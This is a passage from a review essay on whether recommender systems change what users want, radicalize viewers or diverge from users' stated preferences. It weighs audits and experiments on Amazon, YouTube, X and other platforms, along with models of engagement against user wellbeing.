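Here $r_j$ is the number of stars the user gave book $j$, and $m_j$ measures how well the book fits the category, from 0 to 1. The user's normal range is the average of their recent scores, plus or minus two standard deviations. A user counts as having changed preferences when their score goes from above this range to below it, and Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of the scores in between. Suppose someone's thriller scores are 12, 6, 5, 7 and 1, and their normal range stays at 3 to 10. Their Barrier-to-Exit is 6 + 5 + 7 = 18. If their scores had been 12, 6 and 1, it would have been 6.

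After adjusting for how many ratings people gave, Rystrøm found that Barrier-to-Exit grew by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the two decades. This fits the theory, but the sample is very unusual because only 50,626 of the roughly 15 million people in the data had rated enough books and changed preferences in the required way. If Amazon had locked some readers in so well that they never changed, the measure would leave them out, even though they matter most to the theory. The early years also have few observations, which makes the long-term trend less certain.

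The score is a questionable measure of taste, since even a one-star review of a thriller raises the reviewer's thriller score. The data don't record what Amazon recommended, and they include no comparison group of readers who got no recommendations. The trend could come from changes in who reviews books or in which books they buy. Rystrøm acknowledges he didn't find a "smoking gun" for manipulation. Even a perfect version of this measure would show only that people took longer to signal a new preference, not that the recommender had given them the old one.

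### Do people's choices get narrower?

If recommenders make people more predictable, people's choices might also become less varied. Rystrøm summarizes a 2014 study by Nguyen and colleagues, who found that MovieLens showed its users a slightly less diverse set of movies over time. But the decline was smaller for people who followed the recommendations than for people who didn't. This is only weak evidence against the recommender being the cause, because the two groups may have differed in other ways.

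The evidence from Spotify points the other way. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) cites two 2020 studies, by Anderson and colleagues and by Holtz and colleagues, as finding that recommendations reduce the diversity of people's listening over time. It describes the wider literature as often conflicting, partly because a recommender can introduce each person to more items while steering everyone toward the same popular ones. A person who plays fewer genres may have lost interest in the others, or may just be playing what the app recommends.

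Vaez Barenji, Parajuli and Ekstrand (2025), in *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time*, looked for a change in how predictable users were. They used records from 2007 to 2017 for about 876,000 users of Goodreads, a site where people track and rate books. Its recommendations came only from other users until 2011, when it added algorithmic ones. The researchers repeatedly trained the same few standard algorithms on two years of data and tested them on the next two months. Because the algorithms stayed the same, a jump in their accuracy after 2011 might have meant that readers had become easier to predict.

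The study found no clear sign of this. The variety of genres people read did decline gradually after 2012, but the study can't show that recommendations caused the decline. Recommendations are also much less prominent on Goodreads than on a video app, so the result is only modest evidence against the predictability claim for feeds.

### Better model or changed user?

Suppose a recommender predicts someone's clicks more accurately in June than it did in January. Let $A(m, u)$ be the accuracy of model $m$ for a user in state $u$, with 0 standing for January and 1 for June. The improvement has two parts:

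$$A(m_1,u_1) - A(m_0,u_0) = \underbrace{A(m_1,u_0) - A(m_0,u_0)}_{\text{better model}} + \underbrace{A(m_1,u_1) - A(m_1,u_0)}_{\text{changed user}}$$

The platform observes only the total. To separate the parts, it would need $A(m_1,u_0)$, the accuracy of June's model for the person as they were in January. Running June's model on January's clicks doesn't reliably give this value, because the model may have trained on those clicks, and the log contains responses only to items the January feed showed.

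Random assignment doesn't automatically show whether recommendations changed what people want, because a personalized recommender adapts to each group. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes this problem in an experiment that a large Chinese short-video app ran in spring 2022. The app had 28 celebrities record messages telling viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the ranking of these videos for a random tenth of users, until each had seen one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% that week, and use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign ended.

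Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting increase to the algorithm. They say people's reactions to the videos revealed an interest in celebrities that the recommender had underestimated, and that it updated their feeds accordingly. The feeds did change over the following eight weeks, with games taking up a 3.9% larger share of recommended videos than in the comparison group and books a 2.4% smaller share.

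To check whether users had changed as well, the researchers measured the fraction of recommended videos that people played, separately from what the app recommended. This fraction also rose in almost every category. Better choices by the recommender within each category would produce this rise, but so would a new habit of watching late at night. The experiment is good evidence that a small intervention can have lasting effects on what people do, but much weaker evidence that it changed what they want.

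### A study that could tell them apart

A better test would measure people's choices away from the recommender. Researchers could randomly assign people to three months of a chronological feed, a myopic ranked feed or a feed trained by reinforcement learning to maximize long-term engagement. Before and after, everyone would choose videos from the same fixed menus, selected by the researchers. These menus would have to be separate from people's accounts, because a feed can leave lasting traces there, such as the new accounts that users followed in an experiment on X.

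The choices should not affect anyone's later recommendations, and participants should know this. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* cites surveys in which people report choosing content strategically when using a recommender. Someone might skip a video they would enjoy to avoid a week of similar ones. On an ordinary feed, that skip would look like a change in taste.

To test whether the feeds changed what people wanted or only what they knew about the videos, the researchers could first let people choose from titles alone, then have everyone watch a sample of each kind of video and choose again. If the groups' choices differed at first but not after the samples, the feeds had only informed people. A difference that remained would be evidence that the feeds had changed what people wanted, especially if it lasted some weeks after everyone returned to the same feed.

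The researchers could measure predictability without relying on any particular model by using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of a person's choices that go to topic $i$, and a lower $H$ means more predictable choices. Someone who divides their choices equally among four topics has an entropy of 2 bits. If they come to choose one topic 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, their entropy falls to 1.36 bits. *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) uses an entropy-based measure on ordinary logs and finds that people who prefer popular items are more predictable than people who seek out novel ones. But entropy measured on ordinary logs also falls when the feed offers less variety, whereas with a fixed menu it falls only if people choose differently.

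If both ranked feeds lowered entropy equally relative to the chronological feed, ranking would be making people more predictable, but the incentive Russell described wouldn't be needed to explain it. A larger drop with the long-horizon feed would support his argument, especially if that feed's logs also showed it giving up clicks early on.

Such a study would have to be large. Detecting a difference of 0.05 SD between two ranked feeds with 80% probability takes about 6,300 people in each group. The difference could easily be that small, since both feeds would show people much of the same content. A large platform could easily enroll that many users. Outside researchers would have to recruit them, and would also need a long-horizon recommender good enough that people would keep using it for three months.

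## YouTube and the radicalization claim: automated accounts and browsing records

The radicalization claim is easier to test than a claim about changes in what people want, because it concerns which videos people watch and how they get to them. Most of the research is about YouTube. It is hard to separate the effect of what users seek out from the effect of what the algorithm recommends to them. Someone who watches a white nationalist's videos may have looked for them or may have clicked on something YouTube put beside a news clip, and the two viewing histories could look the same.

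### Comment histories and channel links

Zeynep Tufekci's 2018 column described what YouTube had recommended to her. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) looked for signs that other people had moved toward extreme channels. The researchers sorted 281 channels into three communities. The alt-right channels were openly white supremacist. The "alt-lite" channels flirted with the same ideas but rejected the label. The "Intellectual Dark Web" was a loose group of academics and podcast hosts, such as Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan, who discussed controversial subjects without necessarily holding extreme views. The researchers then used 72 million comments on these channels and 68 media channels to follow individual commenters from year to year.

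In 2017, about 1.25 million people commented only on videos from the two milder communities. Of those the researchers could still follow in 2018, about 12%, or more than 60,000 people, commented on at least one alt-right video, compared with about 5% of people who had started on media channels. Roughly 40% of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had once commented only on the milder channels. Few commenters were there to argue. The researchers checked 900 comments by hand and found 5 that criticized the video.

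These histories show that people moved, but not why. Someone who liked alt-lite videos could have found the alt-right through a friend, a forum or a search. To examine the algorithm's role, the researchers collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a visitor who clicks at random. Starting from an alt-lite channel and following YouTube's lists of related channels, the visitor came across an alt-right channel within five clicks about 1 time in 25. With video recommendations, the rate was about 1 in 2,000. Even this lower rate is too high for a real visitor, because the simulation never left the studied channels, while more than 80% of the recommendations on alt-lite videos led elsewhere.

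Four months later, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They categorized nearly 800 political channels, estimated how recommendations directed traffic between the categories, and found that the algorithm favored mainstream media and politically neutral channels over radical ones. (*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) cites another study with the same pattern.) McCann, in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, replied that the result applied only to people with no viewing history. But Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had also collected their recommendations without logging in. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, since people could have been moving toward the alt-right even though YouTube seldom recommended it to anonymous visitors.

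Personalization could make recommendations better or worse. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* (2023) compared clean browsers with real users who searched for antivaccine videos, and found that the real users got more provaccine recommendations than the clean browsers did. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* (2021) accounted for personalization on YouTube, Reddit and the far-right network Gab, and found that only YouTube promoted extreme material.

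In their 2022 *Systematic review*, Yesilada and Lewandowsky counted seven studies of pathways to extremist content, six of which implicated the recommender. One of the six found extremist videos within two clicks of videos made to counter extremism, but that finding doesn't show how many viewers make those two clicks.

### Accounts that accept every recommendation

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 automated accounts to create the missing viewing histories. Each account watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political categories, from very left to very right. The researchers recorded each account's homepage, then had it play whatever YouTube lined up next, for about 20 videos.

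The homepages were strongly partisan. The first video matched the account's category 58% of the time for very-left accounts and 65.5% for very-right ones. But following the recommendations hardly made the videos more extreme. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the average moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left ones.

Over the first ten steps, the share of recommendations that led to channels the researchers called problematic rose from 1.2% to 2.5%. About 36% of accounts came across at least one. Even a small chance per step can produce a figure that large, since a 2% chance at each of 20 steps adds up to a 33% chance of at least one. The list of problematic channels was also broad, and included socialists, religious conservatives and the Intellectual Dark Web as well as QAnon and white nationalists.

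The scripted accounts watched one kind of politics and accepted every recommendation, as Haroon and colleagues acknowledge, whereas real users choose what to watch. People who dislike conspiracy videos will ignore a recommended one, so the audit overstates how far recommendations would lead them. But people who love such videos can pick the most extreme of 20 suggestions every time, and may go further than an account that always takes the top one. An audit also can't show what anyone would have watched without the recommendations.

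### Records of what people watched

*Examining the Consumption of Radical Content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) used the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. An early draft, *Evaluating the scale, growth, and origins of right-wing echo chambers on YouTube*, described a "small but growing" far-right audience. In the published version, that audience was a small and stable share of the people who watched news on YouTube, though its members watched more over time. "Anti-woke" channels, which oppose progressive politics, gained viewers, but the researchers found no clear evidence that these channels led people to the far right.

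On average, extreme videos did not become more common late in long sessions, as we would expect if recommendations led people to more extreme videos. Links from outside YouTube accounted for 36–41% of the views of far-right and anti-woke videos, about the same share as came from other YouTube videos.

Browsing records list the pages people opened, but not the recommendations they saw and ignored. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) recorded both with a browser extension that saved the YouTube pages 1,181 Americans visited between July and December 2020. They used experts' lists to identify "alternative" channels, such as those of Joe Rogan and Candace Owens, and extremist channels, such as that of former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke.

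Fifteen percent of participants watched at least one alternative video and 6% watched an extremist one. Alternative videos made up 3.0% of all the videos participants watched, and extremist videos made up 0.5%. About seven people, or 0.6% of participants, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels, so the study provides little evidence about what that audience is like.

People already subscribed to at least one channel of the same type accounted for 93% of views of alternative videos and 85% of views of extremist videos. About half the views followed a visit to another website, only somewhat more than the 41% for ordinary videos. Viewers also tended to hold matching attitudes beforehand. The study's model predicts that someone with the lowest score for hostile sexism in a 2018 survey would watch 0.4 minutes of alternative videos a week, and someone with the highest score would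 watch 383 minutes.

Chen and colleagues also gave "rabbit hole" a definition strict enough to count. They started with every case in which someone followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video, then added conditions one at a time:

| Condition added | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
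| It led to a more extreme type of channel than the one they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1.0% of participants reached an extremist channel in this way. But the test captures only a first step, because anyone who subscribed after one recommended video would fail the last condition from then on. A single event in the bottom row could therefore be an idle click or the start of a habit. The recommendations also changed once people were watching such material. On a page with an alternative video, 48% of the suggestions were for more alternative videos. In 2020, YouTube rarely introduced people to these channels, but it often recommended more of their videos to existing viewers.

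### Letting the algorithm take over from a viewer

Browsing records lack a comparison with what the algorithm would have chosen by itself, while audits lack a real person's history. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two methods:

1. From a panel of 87,988 Americans, they took 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each. Of these, 32 came from people who watched mostly centrist news and 93 from people who watched a lot of far-right videos.
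2. Four automated accounts watched the first 60 videos in a history, which gave YouTube the same information about all four.
3. One account went on to watch the next 60 videos that the real person had watched.
4. The other three chose their next 60 videos by rule. One took the top recommendation in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.
5. The researchers scored every video by how partisan its channel was and compared the accounts.

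They call the difference the user's preference:

$$\hat{y}^{\text{pref}} = y^{\text{expr}} - y^{\text{alg}}$$

Here $y^{\text{expr}}$ is the score of the videos the person actually watched, and $y^{\text{alg}}$ is the score of the videos an automated account reached by following a rule. The difference would be negative if the algorithm pulled viewers to the right, but it was positive under all three rules. It was small for centrists and large for the heaviest far-right viewers, who would have seen more moderate videos if they had blindly followed YouTube's suggestions.

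The researchers also tested what happens when someone loses interest in the far right. They switched accounts with a far-right history to a centrist's videos. Far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage even after 90.

One problem is that the real person chose the 60 videos while an algorithm was making suggestions. Suppose 3 of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far-right. An account that picks at random will watch 10% far-right videos, while a fan who clicks on them every time will watch 100%. The formula counts the whole 90-point gap as preference, even though YouTube suggested every video. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the claim that the algorithm leads passive viewers to extreme videos, but weaker evidence about what far-right fans would watch if YouTube stopped making suggestions.

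Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) used real people's accounts instead of invented ones in *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*. They asked 1,639 people to log in to their own accounts and start from one of 24 videos. Some participants then clicked on whatever interested them, while others followed a rule, such as always taking the second recommendation. The paper came out in June 2026, but its data are from fall 2020, and a working paper had been online since May 2022.

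Republicans got more conservative recommendations than other people did when they chose videos for themselves, but not when they followed fixed rules. Under both conditions, the current video strongly predicted the politics of the next suggestions, which Brown and colleagues call a content rabbit hole. The range of suggestions narrowed as people went on, and both Democrats and Republicans drifted toward moderately conservative videos rather than opposite extremes.

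Haroon and colleagues had noticed a similar tilt. Accounts that watched equal amounts of very-left and very-right video got homepages that leaned heavily right. The blog post *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes* (2026) reports two possible explanations from the researchers. YouTube may have more conservative videos, or conservative videos may attract more views, watch time and likes. If the second explanation is right, the tilt comes from engagement-based ranking, but it is still very different from the step-by-step radicalization Tufekci described.

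### Steering people and asking what they think

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured people's opinions after watching videos, whereas all the studies above measured what people watched. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, they built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total.

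In the first three experiments, participants watched a starting video and then chose up to four more. After each video, the site offered four suggestions. For some people, three of these agreed with the video they had just seen and one disagreed, while others got two of each. Everyone answered questions about the issue a week before and again right after watching.

With slanted suggestions, the share of liberal videos people chose was 6 percentage points higher among liberals and 12 points lower among conservatives than with balanced suggestions. Opinions barely moved, although the experiments could reliably detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They found only two shifts, both in the same minimum-wage experiment: 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video.

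This is not very surprising, since 12 percentage points over four choices comes to about half a video, which seldom changes anyone's mind about guns. The fourth experiment used a stronger treatment, showing 1,032 participants fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage. Some sequences became more extreme from one video to the next, while others stayed at the same level. The escalating sequences had no more effect on opinions than the others.

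In the experiments where people chose their own videos, they watched for an average of 23 minutes, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of months of viewing. For ethical reasons, Liu and colleagues also avoided white nationalism and vaccine skepticism, the subjects that first made people worry about YouTube.

### The 2019 change and the viewers who are hard to study

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules. It later said watch time from recommendations of this "borderline" material had fallen by 50%, and by the end of the year it reported a 70% drop for such recommendations from channels viewers didn't subscribe to. Chen and colleagues note that nobody had independently checked these figures against people's behavior.

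Most of the better evidence comes from after the change. Chen's and Brown's participants were watching in 2020, and the accounts that copied real viewers ran in early 2023, so Tufekci may have been right about YouTube in 2018. Hosseinmardi and colleagues say testing this would mean recreating the old system, which as far as they know is impossible. Their 2021 study covers the years before the change and found no systematic sign that recommendations caused far-right viewing, but its data didn't show what YouTube was recommending.

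YouTube's own figures give the earlier worry some support. If a change to the recommender could remove half or more of this watch time, the old recommender had been responsible for much of it. The figures don't show whether the viewers were newcomers or people who already believed the earth was flat. A study of YouTube in 2020 or 2023 also can't show how today's system behaves.

Even a small percentage of YouTube's audience is a large number of people, since it has more than 250 million active users in the United States. If 1% of them followed a recommendation to an unfamiliar extremist channel within five months, as in Chen's sample, that would be 2.5 million people. Most of them presumably watched a few minutes and left. The estimate is rough, because 1% of that sample is only about a dozen participants.

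An average can also hide a few badly affected people. If recommendations radicalized one viewer in 10,000, they would radicalize 25,000 of YouTube's American users, but a study with 1,181 participants would have only an 11% chance of including even one of them. The people most at risk are hard to recruit. The median participant in Chen's study watched YouTube for 0.2 hours a week, while the main viewers of alternative channels watched for a median of 29 hours. Neither that study nor the counterfactual-bot experiment recorded viewing on phones. By contrast, *Men, algorithms and how YouTube shapes media consumption* (2026), from the extremism research group ISD, reports that 88% of American men aged 18 to 29 use YouTube and that four in five users spend at least two hours a day on it.

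Channels can also become more extreme. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) argues that extremism is shaped by what creators produce and what the platform rewards them for producing, as well as by viewers' demand. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had already noticed that several alt-right channels began with other subjects. One, called The Golden One, started with workouts and video games and gradually turned to politics. A viewer who subscribed for the workouts could have ended up watching the political videos without ever clicking on a recommendation, and Chen's test would have counted him as having chosen the channel.

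## Audits that compare feeds with what users say they want

Someone who clicks on a YouTube recommendation may regret it ten minutes later. The proxy claim is about that later judgment, so researchers who test it have to ask people what they want and compare the answers with their feeds. Two audits of Twitter, now X, did this, one by asking about individual tweets and the other by asking about people's values. Both are also relevant to the amplification claim.

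### Ten ranked tweets against ten recent ones

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online work platform. Each installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their ranked feed and covered the page so that they couldn't read the tweets first. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, mixed together in random order. They said what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said how partisan it was, whether the author was hostile to the other side, and how they felt about each side after reading it.

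The results support the amplification claim. Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 SD, and more sadness and anxiety, by a little over 0.2 SD each. Tweets in the ranked feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, both by 0.24 SD. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. The researchers also asked the language model GPT-4 the same questions about the tweets and got similar results, so the differences don't just reflect how participants read the tweets.

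Users' choices of whom to follow can't explain these differences, and they may hide part of the algorithm's effect. Users tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them, so years of ranking may have led to more angry posts in the chronological feed too.

Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, because they thought Twitter's A/B tests would favor whatever brought people back. Readers did feel slightly happier (0.12 SD), but they also felt angrier (0.27 SD). After reading the ranked tweets, they felt worse about the other political side (−0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD). These are immediate reactions to single tweets and don't show whether attitudes change in a lasting way. An experiment with nearly 5,000 X users did find lasting changes, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter)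 algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

The evidence on the proxy claim is mixed. Participants wanted the ranked feed's tweets slightly more than the chronological feed's overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Answers ran from −1 ("no") to +1 ("yes"), so one standard deviation is at most one point. The overall gain is therefore equivalent to at most six tweets in a hundred moving up a step, such as from "indifferent" to "yes", and the loss on political tweets to at most 18 in a hundred moving down a step.

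Even the overall gain is unimpressive, because a chronological feed makes no attempt to pick good posts. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. If Milli's participants are typical, those people wanted the posts they saw barely more than the posts in a chronological feed, and they wanted the political posts less.

The participants may not be typical Twitter users. Fifty-six percent were Democrats, compared with 43% of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and they were also younger. Rating 20 tweets one after another also differs from scrolling, where a person might skip most of them and remember one.

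### What people would have picked

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each participant by choosing the ten tweets the person most wanted to see from the same 20 or so, with ties broken at random. The tweets in this feed were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in Twitter's ranking, and readers felt happier.

But the new feed, which had fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and less hostility toward the reader's own side, had about as much hostility toward the other side. So people did want less political hostility, but mainly less of it toward their own side. The new feed also made no significant difference to how readers felt about either party.

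The researchers avoided some of this by breaking ties in favor of tweets without hostility. The resulting feed contained much less hostility and showed people no more of their own side than the other two feeds did. A platform could do better, since it would have thousands of tweets to choose from. Twitter's ranking had already picked about half of the tweets in this experiment for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side.

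### Posts that clash with users' values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) took a less direct approach. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how much they cared about each of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values, which include caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A browser extension collected each person's ranked For You feed and their Following feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow.

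The researchers used a language model trained on human ratings to score how strongly each post expressed each value. They then estimated how each value affected the chance that a post from a followed account would appear in For You. Posts about obeying rules, public safety and tradition were more likely to appear, while posts about caring, dependability and concern for everyone were less likely to.

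Finally, they compared these results with each person's own priorities using a rank correlation, which is +1 when two lists are in the same order and −1 when they are in reverse order. The values in posts from followed accounts matched people's own values fairly well, at 0.30, but the values the algorithm favored when choosing among those posts correlated slightly negatively with them, at −0.15.

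The negative number describes only the algorithm's selection of posts. If someone follows accounts that mostly share their values, their feed may still fit those values reasonably well, even if the algorithm favors the posts that fit them least. The analysis also leaves out posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, which the For You feed mixes in.

The gap was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans:

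| Values compared with the user's own | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm favored | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values the algorithm favored, replication | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Values in posts the user liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

The replication found a similar gap between the parties, but in it the algorithm's choices were very slightly aligned with Republicans' values. The finding that X favors posts that clash with users' values therefore holds up well for Democrats but poorly for Republicans. Users in both parties thought the algorithm suited their values better than it did.

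Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly like and repost things that fit their values, but they also reply to posts they object to. Replies made up only 6.8% of the actions in the study, but X's published weights counted a predicted reply up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Suppose a user's next 100 actions are seven replies and 93 likes. At the maximum weight, the replies contribute 189 points and the likes 93, so two-thirds of the score comes from seven posts the user may have been arguing with. If the algorithm then shows more posts like those, the user may reply to them too, which would lead it to show even more.

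This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers recorded 961 actions by 149 people in the day after they collected the feeds. If 6.8% of those were replies, the finding that Democrats reply to posts that clash with their values depends on about 65 replies from both parties together. The posts that got the most engagement across X also fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats', which could produce a gap between the parties without any replies. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein leaves open whether X has more right-wing posts or Democrats are more willing to argue with what they dislike. A proper test would change the reply weight for a randomly chosen group of users. X has since changed how it weights predicted replies, so the 2024 figures may not reflect its current feed.

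The data did not support some of the publicity. Stanford HAI's own announcement, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), describes people as more likely to react to posts they object to than to posts they agree with. But likes and reposts were positively correlated with agreement, and replies were rare.

### Letting people choose the values

People can hold a value without wanting to read about it. A nurse who cares for people all day might want only jokes from X. Several of the same researchers studied this difference in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026), which reports two experiments from 2025 in which people's values determined the order of their feeds.

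The language model GPT-4o scored each post from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 values. Each value had a weight between −1 and 1, and a post's rank depended on the total after each score was multiplied by its value's weight. If someone weights caring at 1 and power at −0.5, a post that scores 6 on caring and 4 on power gets 6 − 2 = 4 points.

In the first experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They identified the value-ranked version 76% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognized their feed 73% of the time, and those who moved several recognized it 62% of the time.

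Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the average correlation between their settings and their personal values was 0.39. So people tend to ask for posts that express their own values, but the match is loose enough that a post's clash with someone's values, as in Epstein's audit, is only a rough sign that they don't want it.

The order these people created was almost unrelated to X's (average rank correlation 0.06). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. A correlation near zero suggests that X ranks posts without regard to those values, a milder problem than the clash in the other audit. But every post in the experiment came from the For You feed, so X had already discarded many others for reasons the experiment couldn't detect.

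The experiments also measured whether people could recognize their chosen feed and how hard the sliders were to use. Neither measure shows whether people would enjoy the feed for a month. A feed that people design for themselves might also be narrow. Epstein told 404 Media that "value echo chambers" would be "a very scary and dark reality", though he guessed that many people want variety.

### Do people's answers flatter them?

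Economists usually trust what people do more than what they say. Someone may tell a researcher that they want thoughtful news because it sounds better than celebrity gossip, or because they think the researcher hopes to hear it. If so, a gap between a feed and people's answers might show only that the feed matches their actual preferences better than their answers do.

People seem to answer general questions about algorithms differently from questions about actual posts. In 2026, 46% of Americans said they preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. But Milli's participants, who rated tweets one at a time, slightly preferred the ones the algorithm had picked. Poll respondents may have been judging the word "algorithm" more than their own feeds.

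The heaviest users in the poll leaned the other way, with 44% preferring algorithmic feeds and 38% chronological ones. An earlier YouGov poll found that 51% of adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds, up from 38% in March 2023. A poll can't show whether people who like algorithmic feeds use social media more, or whether people come to like whatever they are used to.

Participants' wish to please or impress the researchers is a less convincing explanation for Milli's results. Someone who says yes or no to everything does so for both feeds, so the habit cancels out in the comparison. A more serious possibility is that participants rejected angry political tweets because wanting them looks bad. But a taste for hostility toward their opponents is probably the first thing they would have hidden, and they kept about as much of that hostility as Twitter had shown them.

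The objection applies more strongly to Epstein's audit, because a questionnaire about values can encourage people to describe who they would like to be. The values people reported did predict what they liked and reposted, so their answers carried some information. However, reposts appear under the user's own name, so they may also be partly for show.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to reduce participants' incentive to look good by having them put together a feed for an invented person instead of for themselves. They interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The participants' feeds used more reliable sources than a feed designed to maximize engagement, and participants found them more satisfying. But people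 also like to look responsible when choosing for others, and they may choose differently for themselves. The researchers recruited only people whose behavior conflicted with what they said they wanted, so the study can't show how common such gaps are.

### Why behavior can mislead too

Kleinberg and colleagues also use a bowl of chips to explain the problem with inferring what people want from what they do. A party guest who has emptied the bowl may want more chips, or may hope the host will put the bowl somewhere else. A well-meaning host who simply refills whatever people eat will fail a guest who wanted the bowl moved.

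Their model splits a user into an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. After each post, there is a probability $q$ that the thoughtful self still wants more. Until it has had enough, each post is worth $v$ to it on average, and after that posts are worth nothing. Every post also costs $W$, the value of doing something else with the time. But with probability $p$, a post hooks the impulsive self, which moves straight on to the next one without asking whether it's time to stop. On average the user sees $1/(1-q)$ posts they want and then $p/(1-p)$ they don't, so the value of a visit is

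$$\frac{v-W}{1-q} - W\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Take $v = 2$ and $W = 1$, and suppose a platform tries three changes to its feed:

| Feed | $q$ | $p$ | Posts seen per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 9 |
| More interesting | 0.95 | 0.50 | 21 | 19 |
| More compulsive | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| More compulsive still | 0.90 | 0.95 | 29 | −9 |

The more interesting feed and the more compulsive one both nearly double the length of a visit, so either would pass an A/B test on time spent. But the more interesting feed doubles the value to the user, while the more compulsive one removes almost all of it. The last feed would make visits longer still, but a user who could foresee this would stop coming. The model thus reproduces the familiar pattern of someone using an app for hours a day and then suddenly deleting their account.

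The platform in this model tries to make users happy but fails because it mistakes their behavior for their preferences. This is a cleaner example of a proxy going wrong than most accounts of social media, which usually also blame advertising revenue. Kleinberg and colleagues don't think engagement is always misleading. For some content, it is a good guide to what users want, and a platform can safely offer more of what they engage with. They suggest that even a small amount of data besides engagement could help a platform tell which kind of content it is serving.

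The model doesn't fully resolve the economists' objection. It assumes that the thoughtful self's preferences are the real ones, which is a value judgment that the model doesn't establish. Even if we accept that judgment, survey answers might reflect how people want to appear to a researcher rather than what their thoughtful selves prefer. Better evidence would come from people who give something up to get what they say they want.

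### Paying to use an app less

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) review their 2020 experiment in *Digital addiction*. They recruited about 2,000 American adults and tracked the time participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could set daily limits for each app, which took effect the next day. When someone reached a limit, the phone blocked the app.

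In the group, 89% of people set a limit, though they didn't have to and earned nothing for doing so. Over 12 weeks, the group used these apps 22 minutes a day (16%) less than the comparison group. They were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks. Someone who only wanted to sound disciplined could have given the disciplined answer in the survey without setting limits. The researchers helped people set limits that matched their ideal use, and they expect that the feature would have had less effect without that help.

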